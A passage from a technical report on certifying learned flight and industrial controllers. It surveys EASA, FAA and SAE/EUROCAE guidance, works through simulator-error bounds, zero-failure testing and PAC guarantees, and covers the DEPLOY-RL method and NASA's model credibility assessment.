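The example is in one respect easier than a learned controller, because engineers can compare the network with a table that gives the right answer for each of its entries. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such table. The ACAS X table itself came from an optimisation that used a model of how aircraft move, and the constituent ODD of the network that compresses the table does not show whether that model was right.

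### The draft that adds reinforcement learning

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement, the new issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA calls it a "vector of exploration" and the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The roadmap's consolidation phase, which includes the work on binding rules, runs until 2027 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

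The announcement gives the scope of the draft but does not describe what an applicant would have to show about a simulator, a set of training scenarios or a reward. EASA provides the draft on a consultation page, and any objectives in it could still change.

An applicant can use Issue 02 to work out some of what to expect by substituting training episodes for the dataset, the reward for the labels, and a verification environment for the test recordings. AMLAS-RL, the York method, already makes a similar substitution. But Issue 02 doesn't help an applicant decide how faithful a simulator has to be, because that question doesn't arise in the same form with a dataset of real recordings.

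EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors contains a principle for AI-based tools used by approved organisations, and it could matter here. If people rely on a tool's output without fully and independently verifying it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A tool whose output is verified in this way may not need qualification.

An ordinary physics simulator is not an AI-based tool, so the principle does not strictly cover it, although it might cover a simulator that is a learned model. If EASA applied the principle to all training simulators, an applicant would have to either qualify the simulator or verify the finished policy completely without it. Few applicants could do the latter for a policy with many continuous inputs.

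### The proposed European rule

NPA 2025-07 is closer to law than the concept papers. In it, EASA proposes "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to aviation indirectly, through aviation's own rules. EASA's aim, set out in the terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is to meet those requirements while keeping the use of AI in aviation safe.

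Under the Act, training and test data must reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. For a landing policy, this would presumably include the winds and runways at the airports it will serve. The wording fits recorded data better than a simulator, which can generate any number of approaches to an airport with winds unlike those found there.

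The NPA covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabeled data. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning. The NPA is generic, so a second proposal has to fit it into the rules for each area of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic management.

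Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March. As of September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal. EASA therefore has at least three steps left before a binding European rule covers learned controllers: finishing the generic specifications, adapting them to each area, and extending them to reinforcement learning. It could take some of these steps together.

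### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

Authorities often accept industry standards as a means of compliance, as they do with DO-178C for conventional software. ARP6983/ED-324, which a joint SAE and EUROCAE committee set up in 2019 is drafting, could serve the same purpose for machine learning. A vote on a draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. At that time, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its latest annual report, and *WG-114*, the committee's page on the EUROCAE site, gives a new target of 31 December 2026.

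The first issue covers only supervised learning for models that stay frozen after deployment, and only up to Level C, the level for major failure conditions. The committee plans to add further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in a second issue. It is also preparing a separate gap analysis, with a target of June 2027, which should identify what reinforcement learning would require beyond the first issue but not supply the missing requirements. The first issue has taken about seven years, and a standard for learned controllers will probably not appear soon.

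The limit at Level C would exclude a pitch-hold policy that could cause a catastrophe by itself. But when designers divide a critical function between two independent parts under ARP4754, one part has to meet Level A and the other may go as low as Level C. A learned policy at Level C could therefore work under a conventional Level A monitor that overrides dangerous commands. If the committee extends the standard to reinforcement learning and keeps the limit, this is the most likely way for a learned flight controller to comply with the standard.

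DO-178C sets no failure probability for software, but the committee's slides treat safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at stated thresholds, with some acceptable rate of error that someone then has to measure. A major failure condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. If a policy's errors led directly to such a condition, showing with 95% confidence that its error rate is below this limit would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years on one test rig. A hundred simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, could do it in under two weeks. This makes statistical testing practical for low-level functions, provided that the authority trusts the simulators.

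### The United States

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the FAA, like EASA, is still developing guidance. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is frozen before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA plans to proceed in small steps, start where the risk is low and use industry standards where it can. The roadmap creates no new requirements for applicants.

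An American applicant with a learned controller would therefore have to agree with the FAA on the evidence for that project. They could adapt the evidence to the aircraft, and the applicant may be able to propose an environment definition as part of it. But two applicants with similar controllers could face different simulator requirements, and outsiders may never learn the details. Since the FAA plans to use industry standards, the slow progress of ARP6983/ED-324 affects American applicants as much as European ones.

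### Road vehicles and medical devices

The main AI standard for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, is voluntary and deliberately general. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, its purpose is to describe the safety-related properties that a manufacturer can use to build a convincing safety argument, without going into particular AI methods. Slides by the consultancy Critical Systems Labs quote the standard's statement that it is not possible to provide detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, so each project has to make its own argument. exida (2025), a company that assesses such systems, considers it a new task for assessors to confirm that the training data cover the entire operating domain. Binding rules are more specific about where a system may operate. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in the countries that apply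 it, allows the system to take over only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions. The system must also recognise when its operating conditions no longer hold and ask the driver to take control. A rule like this limits the operational domain but does not specify how closely a training simulator must resemble those roads.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pays more attention to the patients and the place of use. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, it recommends that manufacturers describe the intended environment, such as a hospital or a home, and show that their development and test data represent the intended patients. FDA guidance is not binding, but the regulation for automated insulin-dosing controllers is, and it requires clinical data that represent the intended patients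 and the relevant situations of use. If a policy learned to dose insulin in simulations of adults at rest, the manufacturer would therefore need clinical evidence from children to sell it for them, and from people who exercise if they are among its intended users.

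## What can and cannot be certified from a given environment?

In the insulin example, simulations of adults at rest were not enough to support a claim about children. Every learned controller has a similar limit, which engineers can make precise by writing the safety claim in a standard form.

### The form of a claim

Let π be a frozen policy and S a safety property, such as "no hard landing". Let E be the set of environments in the environment definition. One environment is a complete choice of wind, runway grip, aircraft mass, sensor delay and everything else that the definition lets vary. An applicant can make a worst-case claim or a statistical claim:

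- Worst case: for every environment in E, π satisfies S. (If the environments include random gusts, the claim is that π violates S with probability at most q in each of them.)
- Statistical: for an environment picked at random from a distribution D on E, π violates S with probability at most q. The applicant makes this claim with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

Suppose a policy lands hard whenever gusts exceed 24 knots, which happens on one approach in 200,000, and never otherwise. If E includes gusts up to 25 knots, the worst-case claim is false, but the statistical claim is true for q = 10⁻⁵. If an airline then uses the policy at a windier airport, where such gusts occur on one approach in 500, the hard-landing rate rises to 0.2%, even though every gust is still within E. A true worst-case claim would still hold at the new airport, but it is much harder to prove.

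E also limits which properties an applicant can make claims about. For neural-network controllers, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes specifications over the states of a plant model. If the model does not include tyre temperature, an applicant cannot use it to show that the tyres stay cool. If every simulated aircraft weighs 60 tonnes, the claim covers only 60-tonne aircraft.

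A wider E makes the claim more useful but harder to satisfy. If E includes losing all engines just before the runway, there may be no policy that satisfies S, in which case the applicant has to narrow E or relax S.

The environments in E are mathematical models, so a claim about a real aircraft also needs a bound on how much the aircraft can differ from them.

### How simulator errors add up

In the landing example, continuing the approach led to a hard landing 2% of the time in the simulator and 3% of the time in reality. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so here it is 0.01.

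We can run the simulator and reality side by side, using the same random number between 0 and 1 to decide both landings. Both are soft if the number is below 0.97 and hard if it is above 0.98, and in between only the real one is hard. Both hard-landing rates are correct, and the outcomes differ only 1% of the time. This pairing is called a coupling. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) gives the general result that any two distributions have a coupling whose chance of disagreement equals their total variation distance.

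*Dual-Frontier* (2026) applies couplings to whole sequences of steps:

1. Start the simulator and reality in the same state, with the same policy. If the policy makes random choices, use the same ones in both.
2. Couple the next states. If the distance is at most ε for every state and action, the two stay identical with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. Repeat this for H steps. The two stay identical throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)^H.
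4. Whenever they stay identical, either both violate S or neither does.

The two failure probabilities can therefore differ by at most the chance that the sequences separate:

|P_real(failure) − P_sim(failure)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H

Many papers, including *World Models in Pieces* (2026), use the simpler bound Hε. It is almost the same when Hε is small, but it is useless as a bound on a probability when it exceeds 1.

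A 60-second landing with ten decisions a second has H = 600. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 0.058. A policy that never failed in the simulator could therefore still fail on almost 6% of real landings. Reducing the bound to 10⁻⁵ requires an ε of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸.

Nobody could measure wind that precisely. If gust speed follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, an error of 0.25 millimetres per second in its average puts the assumed distribution at a distance of 10⁻⁴ from the true one. To reduce that distance to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, the error would have to be below about 0.00004 millimetres per second.

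The bound may not save any flight testing either. Suppose the simulator's only flaw is that it omits one sudden sensor fault. Showing with 95% confidence that the fault has a probability below 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per step takes about 180 million fault-free steps, or 300,000 landings. The same number of failure-free landings with the policy in control would directly support a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. The advantage of using the bound is that landings by human pilots also count towards the 300,000 if the fault does not depend on who is flying.

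### Why this is a worst case

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, construct two systems that show the result cannot be improved without further information. One system stays in a good state forever. The other moves to a bad state with probability ε at each step and never returns. After H steps, the second system is in the bad state with probability exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^H. (Their own error measure is twice the total variation distance.)

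For landing, this means that the aircraft crashes the first time it departs from the simulation. Most real departures are far milder. If a gust pushes the aircraft ten centimetres further left than in the simulator, the policy will probably steer back, but the coupling argument treats the two runs as permanently separated.

The bound also uses the largest error in any state, even one the policy rarely visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a related bound on expected reward that averages the error over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the simulator. If the landing simulator were exact except in the last 60 steps, H would effectively be 60, and the gap for ε = 10⁻⁴ would fall from 5.8% to 0.6%. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that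 progress has to come from how engineers build the simulator rather than from tighter analysis.

Total variation is also a poor measure for models without much randomness. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the distance is 1 whenever two distributions have no outcomes in common, however close those outcomes are. If a simulator predicts exactly 70 metres per second and the aircraft flies at 70.001, the prediction is as wrong by this measure as a prediction of 20. Measuring how far apart the states are is more sensible for such models.

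### Why a stabilising controller tolerates an imperfect model

Let ε now be the size of the simulator's error in one step, for example in millimetres of height. Let L be the largest factor by which the controller and plant together can stretch a difference between two states in one step. If the simulated and real aircraft are already a distance d_t apart, then

d_{t+1} ≤ L · d_t + ε

Starting from no difference, this gives after H steps

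d_H ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^{H−1}) = ε · (L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

The results for a 600-step landing depend enormously on L:

| L | Largest difference after 600 steps | If ε is 1 millimetre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | About 39,000ε | 39 metres |
| 1 | 600ε | 60 centimetres |
| 0.95 | Just under 20ε | 2 centimetres |

When L is below 1, the difference never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the flight lasts. Each step adds a new error, but feedback shrinks the old ones. This is why engineers can design a good control law on an approximate model. In the earlier example with the command u = −1.5x, L was 0.5 for a plant with b = 1, so the difference could not exceed 2ε. With b = 1.5, L was 1.25 and the difference had no limit.

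Asadi and colleagues prove a version for random environments. They measure the distance between two distributions by how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one into the other. Their theorem applies to a fixed sequence of actions and uses the smaller of the model's L and the real system's L. The same reasoning works with feedback if L includes the policy. Engineers can then calculate L in the simulator and need real measurements only for ε.

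This gives a usable safety margin. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the runway's centre line and never strays more than 4.5 metres from it in simulation. With L = 0.95, the real aircraft also stays within 5 metres if the model's error is at most 2.5 centimetres per step.

L is usually below 1 only near the intended path. *Geometry Induced Contraction Degradation and Stabilization of Learning Enabled Observers* (2026) states the resulting limit on disturbances for learned estimators of a system's state. If errors shrink only within a radius r, the disturbance per step may be at most (1 − L) · r. For a radius of 1 metre and L = 0.95, that is 5 centimetres. A larger disturbance could push the system out of the region where the guarantee holds. *Learning Certified Control using Contraction Metric* (2020) gives a similar bound for learned controllers in continuous time.

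The argument also assumes that behaviour is smooth. The landing policy switches from continuing to going around at a threshold, so a tiny difference in measured gusts can send two aircraft on completely different paths. No finite L can bound the change in path relative to the change in gusts. The applicant would have to show that both paths are safe near the threshold.

### What a clean test record supports

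An applicant can test the policy and count failures instead of bounding the simulator's error. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so n runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n, the same as for conventional software.

Medical researchers call this bound the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

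Supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per landing takes 300,000 failure-free landings. At a minute each, this is 5,000 hours of flight, which is practical only in a simulator. If one landing fails, the total required rises to about 474,000. If the developers retrain the policy after the failure, they have to start again from zero because the policy has changed.

The usual calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of failing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have tuned the system to pass the test. A policy with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁵ has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 landings without a failure. If developers submit 20 different policies with this failure rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

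Runs also have to be independent. Suppose all 300,000 simulated landings use weather from the same 100 recorded days. If the policy fails only in a kind of weather that occurs one day in 200, there is about a 60% chance that none of the recorded days includes it. Simulating more landings in the same weather would not lower that chance. *CUBICS* (2026), which concerns machine learning components in vehicles, points to methods that let the failure rate depend on environmental conditions instead of assuming a single rate.

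Operational evidence can be unclear too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers cases where the assessor doesn't know which types of failure occurred. For two failures and two possible types, it calculates the confidence for each way the failures could be divided between the types and uses the lowest value.

An applicant who moves to a new domain can still use some of the evidence from earlier tests. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle moving from a domain where 14% of scenarios are adverse to one where 9% are. In this example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old domain count as about 120 in the new one. This ratio depends on prior beliefs about how the two domains compare, so an authority would need to agree to those beliefs first.

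### What happens outside E

Suppose an applicant has shown that the failure probability inside E is at most 10⁻⁵, but 0.1% of operations fall outside E. With no evidence about those operations, the applicant has to assume that they could all fail:

0.999 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.00101

The overall claim is therefore only about 10⁻³, a hundred times weaker than the claim inside E. Further testing inside E hardly helps, because even with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ there, the overall figure would still be about 10⁻³.

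Assuming that every operation outside E fails is pessimistic. If the policy and the pilot together handle 99% of these operations, the total falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. But the applicant needs evidence for that 99%, and by definition tests inside E do not provide it. A backup controller could also handle these operations if it takes over in time.

The 0.1% also needs evidence. If 1,000 recorded approaches all fall inside E, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share outside. Suppose the applicant wants an overall limit of 10⁻⁵ and splits it equally between failures inside E and operations outside it. Showing that the outside share is at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ then takes 600,000 recorded approaches, all inside E. Airlines could collect these on ordinary flights, provided the aircraft record all the variables in E and the policy's own actions do not change the conditions it meets.

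### What robust training adds

The methods in the table either make a policy less sensitive to its environment or provide evidence about a finished policy, but none removes the need to justify E.

| Method | What it can support | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust training | A policy with good worst-case return over E, and a worst-case claim if engineers can solve the problem exactly | The real environment is in E |
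| Domain randomisation | Better average performance over D, but usually no claim without separate tests | The real environment resembles those in training |
| Closed-loop reachability analysis | A worst-case claim over a limited number of steps | The plant equations, with their stated errors, include the real plant |
| PAC guarantees | A statistical claim over D | Sampled environments come from the same distribution as those in service |

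Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, express the goal of robust training, the best worst-case return, as

max over π of [ min over e in E of the expected return of π in e ]

Suppose the only reward is −1 for a failure. The worst-case return is then minus the highest failure probability in E, so an exact solution directly provides a worst-case claim. But finding one is intractable for a general E, so developers often train a second policy, called an adversary, to look for the most harmful disturbances. If the adversary finds nothing harmful, it may just not have searched well enough.

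One way to make the problem solvable is to let the worst environment differ for each state and action, a condition called rectangularity. An aircraft could then be heavy in one state and light in the next, which is physically impossible. A policy that copes with this will be more cautious than it needs to be. Xu and colleagues describe less conservative alternatives that link the uncertainty in different states. Another approach lets the distribution over environments vary within limits, and so uses what engineers know about how likely each environment is.

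### What domain randomisation adds

In domain randomisation, developers change the simulator's parameters at random during training, for example by giving the aircraft a new mass and sensor delay in each episode. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that the aim is for the real world to fall within the range of simulated ones. The method is popular because it is simple, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) considers it able to reduce every kind of gap between simulator and reality. But *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found that more randomisation made the policy more robust but also more conservative, which limited its performance.

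The theory is much less developed than the practice. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a bound on the loss in performance that grows as N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators. Doubling N therefore makes the bound more than eight times looser. The bound grows this fast partly because uniform randomisation ignores any data from the real system. The paper studies a version that uses such data to concentrate on plausible simulators. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization of a Cart-Pole System* (2026) reports finding only bounds that require a finite set of actions, whereas an aircraft's elevator can move to any angle in its range.

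*SPiDR* (2025) gives a more worrying example, in which a policy has to choose between two actions while keeping the expected cost of unsafe behaviour within a budget. The more rewarding action meets the budget in training, whatever mixture of simulators the developers use, but exceeds it in reality. Domain randomisation therefore always produces an unsafe policy, however close the simulators are to the real environment. The excess shrinks as the simulators get closer, so a stricter budget in training would solve the problem if engineers knew how much margin to leave.

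### What reachability analysis adds

Closed-loop reachability analysis follows a whole set of states instead of one simulated run. In the earlier example, the next error was (1 − 1.5b) · x. Suppose b may lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 and a disturbance adds up to 0.1 in either direction. The factor 1 − 1.5b then lies between −0.8 and −0.2. If the initial error is at most 4, the next one is at most

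0.8 × 4 + 0.1 = 3.3

The limit falls to 2.74 after another step, then to about 2.29, and continues towards 0.5. This proves that the error never exceeds 4 for any b in the range and any permitted disturbance, even if both change at every step. But if the real b is 1.5, the proof does not apply, and the error grows.

Real networks are harder to certify because their outputs are not a simple multiple of the input. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes tools such as CORA, which enclose the possible outputs in simple shapes that are easier to calculate with. The shapes are slightly too large, so a tool may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

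The networks in published tests are small. *Closing the Loop* uses nine benchmarks from a 2025 competition. One is an adaptive cruise control that has to keep its distance when the car in front brakes suddenly. Its network has five layers of 20 units each, and another benchmark's network has layers of 100, 100 and 20 units.

The benchmarks also replace continuous motion with short steps, which adds error. For the equation dx/dt = −x, for example, a simple step of 0.1 seconds multiplies x by 0.9, but the exact factor is about 0.905. To make a claim about continuous motion, engineers have to include this error in the disturbance and check what happens between steps.

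Cameras raise a further difficulty because nobody has exact equations for the images a camera will produce. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) cites earlier work that replaced the camera with a generative model, a network that produces images from the state. The resulting proof is about the generated images, and it applies to the real camera only if the model can produce the images that camera would capture, which is again the fidelity problem.

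### What PAC guarantees add

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC guarantee is a statistical claim that a policy's failure rate or cost is below some limit with a stated confidence. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) obtains such a guarantee from the training environments themselves, without a separate set of tests. With probability 1 − δ,

true cost ≤ training cost + √[(K + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

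N is the number of training environments. K measures how far training has moved the policy from a starting point that the developers chose before they saw any of those environments. (Strictly, both the starting point and the result are probability distributions over policies.)

Suppose the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, K is 20 and δ is 0.01. If a policy fails in 2% of 1,000 training environments, its true failure rate is at most 14%, with 99% confidence. With the same 2% rate in 100,000 environments, the bound falls to about 3.2%. Reducing the added term to 10⁻⁵ would take about 190 billion environments, whereas 460,000 failure-free tests of a finished policy would bound its failure rate at 10⁻⁵ with the same confidence. The method is useful when environments are scarce and the acceptable failure rate is high, but a poor choice for an aircraft function with a strict limit.

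As with the earlier bound on a network's error rate, the samples must represent the conditions in service. A guarantee based on 100,000 simulated environments therefore applies only to the simulator.

### A barrier certificate from sampled runs

A barrier certificate is a function that marks a region of states from which a controller should remain safe. Engineers normally need the plant's equations to prove that a certificate is valid. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) instead estimates the certificate from sampled runs.

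The method first trains a policy in the usual way, then records 1,000 runs and labels each as safe or unsafe. The policy receives each state as an image, which a second network compresses into a short list of numbers. In this compressed space, the method constructs a strict safe region and a more generous one. The safety of states between the two is uncertain, so it trains the policy further on runs that lead to them.

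The experiments test the method on a simulated four-legged robot (Ant) and on CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole. The table gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe run, at a confidence setting of δ = 0.001.

| | After initial training | After further ordinary training | After training on uncertain states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.09 to 0.18 |
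| CartPole | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.43 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

The targeted training made the bounds lower and narrower, and the policies earned more reward than with ordinary training. But an upper bound of 0.15 is still 15,000 times 10⁻⁵, and CartPole is one of the easiest control problems.

More runs would tighten the bounds. For N runs with k violations and a certificate with d adjustable parameters, the formula is

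[m + √(2m · ln(1/δ))] / N, where m = k + d − 1

With no violations and 11 parameters, reaching 10⁻⁵ would take about 2.2 million runs. That is roughly three times as many as only counting failures would take at the same confidence, but the applicant would also learn which states are safe.

Prashant and Easwaran do not need equations for the plant, but they assume that training runs are representative of deployment runs, an assumption they call "trivial". For a physical robot, it would be the hardest assumption to justify, because an error in the simulated friction could change every run. Both of their experiments are in simulation, where the assumption is easy to satisfy.

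### DEPLOY-RL

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, address the decision that an industrial operator has to make about a finished policy. Their method gives one of three answers: deploy the policy, reject it, or abstain and use a conventional controller instead. The operator first writes a "deployment contract" with four parts:

- a distribution of operating conditions, with 70% normal and 30% stressful ones in their experiments
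- the highest acceptable failure probability, 5%
- the permitted risk of approving an unsafe policy, 10%
- the fallback controller

This is close to a statistical environment definition, and it has the advantage of putting the distribution and the acceptable risk in the same document.

The method runs the policy in a simulator under different amounts of noise, delay and drift, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. A neural network then predicts the policy's risk from these runs. The method adds a safety margin to this prediction and approves the policy only if the total is at most 5%.

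The margin comes from conformal calibration. Jang and colleagues test each of about 500 other policies in fresh conditions from the contract and score how badly the network underestimated the unsafe ones. They set the margin at the 451st smallest score. If a new policy is of the same kind as the other 500, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the margin is about 10%.

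The method was tested on a digital twin of a papermaking process and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. It reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies, compared with 79.8%. Its search needed 152 simulated runs, while most comparable methods needed 280 to 320.

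The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It limits to 10% the chance that a policy is both unsafe and approved, counted over all the policies the method assesses, including those it rejects. If the method approved only 10% of policies, all of the approved ones could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. An authority would care more about the share of approved policies that are unsafe. The experiments measured this share, but the guarantee does not limit it.

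The guarantee also applies to the decision method across many policies, but an applicant usually has one. Jang and colleagues require that the new policy and the 500 calibration policies be interchangeable, and list selection bias as a violation. An applicant who trains 50 policies and submits the best introduces this bias, so the 10% figure no longer strictly applies.

The scoring rule can also treat a correct prediction as a large error. Suppose a policy fails in 20% of conditions and the network correctly predicts 0.2. The rule compares this with 1, the label for any unsafe policy, and gives a score of 0.8. If more than about a tenth of the calibration policies were like this, the margin would be around 0.8 and the method would approve nothing. The method can work only if unsafe policies are rare in the calibration set, or if the network predicts close to 1 for most of them.

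A 5% failure rate may be acceptable in papermaking, where a failure can mean the paper is too moist. That rate is 5,000 times as high as 10⁻⁵. Jang and colleagues say their method should not replace the certification rules for aviation or medical devices.

Jang and colleagues also measured what happens when operation does not match the contract. The share of approved policies that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2% with a 10% shift in conditions, and to 19.4% with a 30% shift. Regular recalibration reduced the latter figure to 9.2%. These shifts were also simulated, so they do not include errors in the simulator's own physics. The researchers describe their guarantees as "simulator-relative" and recommend checking the digital twin's fidelity and running a policy in shadow mode, where it has no control over the plant, before relying on it.

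## How is a simulator shown to match the real system?

A failure rate measured in a simulator applies to the real plant only to the extent that the two behave alike. Engineers examine this in a credibility assessment, a structured judgement of whether they can trust a model for a particular decision. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) is one of the most detailed public guides. NASA wrote the first version after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version has 43 requirements covering what engineers must do and report, and leaves the methods to each discipline.

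### The steps of a credibility assessment

Suppose the earlier policy u = −1.5x holds an aircraft's pitch, where x is the pitch error. If b is how strongly the aircraft responds to a command, the next error is (1 − 1.5b) · x, so errors shrink only if b is between 0 and about 1.33. The engineers have a simulator with a fixed b and want to know how far to trust it.

The first step is to state the decision, here whether to let the policy fly the aircraft at about 70 metres per second with a safety pilot on board. NASA requires a record of this intended use and of the model's criticality. Criticality depends on how bad a wrong decision would be and how heavily the decision relies on the model. The safety pilot makes a wrong decision less dangerous.

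Next, the engineers vary each quantity in the simulator to find out which ones matter. Raising b from 1 to 1.1 changes the factor 1 − 1.5b from −0.5 to −0.65, so b matters.

They then estimate b from flight data. Suppose commands of 1, 2 and −1 degrees change the pitch by 1.1, 1.9 and −0.9 degrees. The value that minimises the squared errors is

b = (1 × 1.1 + 2 × 1.9 + 1 × 0.9) / (1² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 0.97

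A model usually fits the data it was tuned on, so the engineers compare its predictions with data they held back. For a command of −2, it predicts a pitch change of −1.93 degrees, and the measured change is −2.1 degrees. For a command of 1.5, it predicts 1.45 degrees, and the measured change is 1.35 degrees. If the engineers had decided beforehand to accept errors of up to 0.2 degrees, the model passes. In its handbook to the standard, NASA (2026) recommends fixing such limits before the comparison so that a tight budget does not influence them. It also warns that a flight simulation may need hundreds of adjustments, and that one adjustment can improve the match in one scenario and worsen it in another.

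Five measurements leave considerable uncertainty about b. If the engineers conclude that b lies between 0.85 and 1.1, the factor is between about −0.28 and −0.65, so errors shrink for every value of b in that range.

Finally, they state where the model stops being valid. All the tests were run at 70 metres per second, but the force on an elevator grows roughly with the square of airspeed. At 85 metres per second, b would be about 1.43 and each error would be 14% larger than the last. The simulator keeps b fixed, so it would still show the aircraft settling down. If b at the test speed is 1.1, the upper estimate, the aircraft could become unstable at about 77 metres per second.

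NASA calls the region where a model compares well with reality the model's domain of validation. Engineers may use a model outside this domain, but they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and what the likely consequences are.

All of this assumes that the simulator's code correctly implements its equations. NASA therefore wants engineers to verify the code first. Otherwise they may mistake a programming error for a flaw in the aircraft model, or accept a simulator in which two errors cancel out.

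### How close is close enough?

The NASA standard grades a model's validation evidence from 0 to 4.

| Level | What the model has to match | Range covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | The real system in its operating environment, for all outputs | The whole range of operation |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment, for all important outputs | A significant part of the range |
| 2 | A similar system, for some important outputs | Points within the range |
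| 1 | Nothing measured yet, but the concept is sound and suits the problem | None |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | None |

(At Levels 2 to 4, engineers may instead compare the model with a more detailed one that has already reached that level.)

NASA sets no minimum level. Each project chooses its own thresholds, and the engineers report any shortfall to the decision-maker. They also grade other factors, such as the origin of the data and the quality of technical reviews, but NASA advises against combining the grades because good paperwork cannot make up for a missing comparison with the aircraft.

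A model validated at Level 4 can still be simple. One model predicts how much power the International Space Station's solar arrays produce when other parts of the station shade them. It uses simplified geometry and largely ignores light reflected from nearby hardware. NASA rates its validation Level 4 because the predictions agree with measurements from orbit over the full range of operation.

For a comparison to be favourable, the uncertainty ranges of the model and the measurements must at least overlap. This is a weak requirement, because poor measurements have wider ranges, which overlap more easily. In the landing example, suppose the simulator's hard-landing rate is 2%, with a range from 1.8% to 2.2%. The 1,000 real approaches that the engineers held back include 30 hard landings, which gives a range from about 2.0% to 4.3%. The ranges overlap, so the simulator meets the requirement,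 even though the true rate could be above 2.4%, in which case the policy should go around. NASA recommends a statistical test when the overlap is small, but a standard test would not show a significant difference here either (p ≈ 0.07).

A better criterion would be based on the decision and require the whole estimated range for the real rate to lie on one side of 2.4%. If the true rate is 2%, meeting this criterion would take roughly 5,000 recorded approaches.

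ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (V&V 40), whose 2018 edition is still current, also ties the evidence to the decision. It covers physics-based models of medical devices. Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues describe it as a risk-informed way to establish credibility for a specific use. As in NASA's standard, the risk combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.

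ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies V&V 40 to a tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shinbone. The model is used to find the worst-case size, which is then tested physically for fatigue. If the real stresses in three sizes were 100, 110 and 120, a model that overestimated all of them by 20% would still identify the right size. A model that was exact for two sizes but 25% too high for the middle one would wrongly identify the middle size, even though its average error is smaller.

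Training a policy also depends on ranking, because the learner must identify the best action. The tray model ranks a few sizes once, but a training simulator has to rank the actions correctly in every state that matters.

### Virtual tests of automated vehicles

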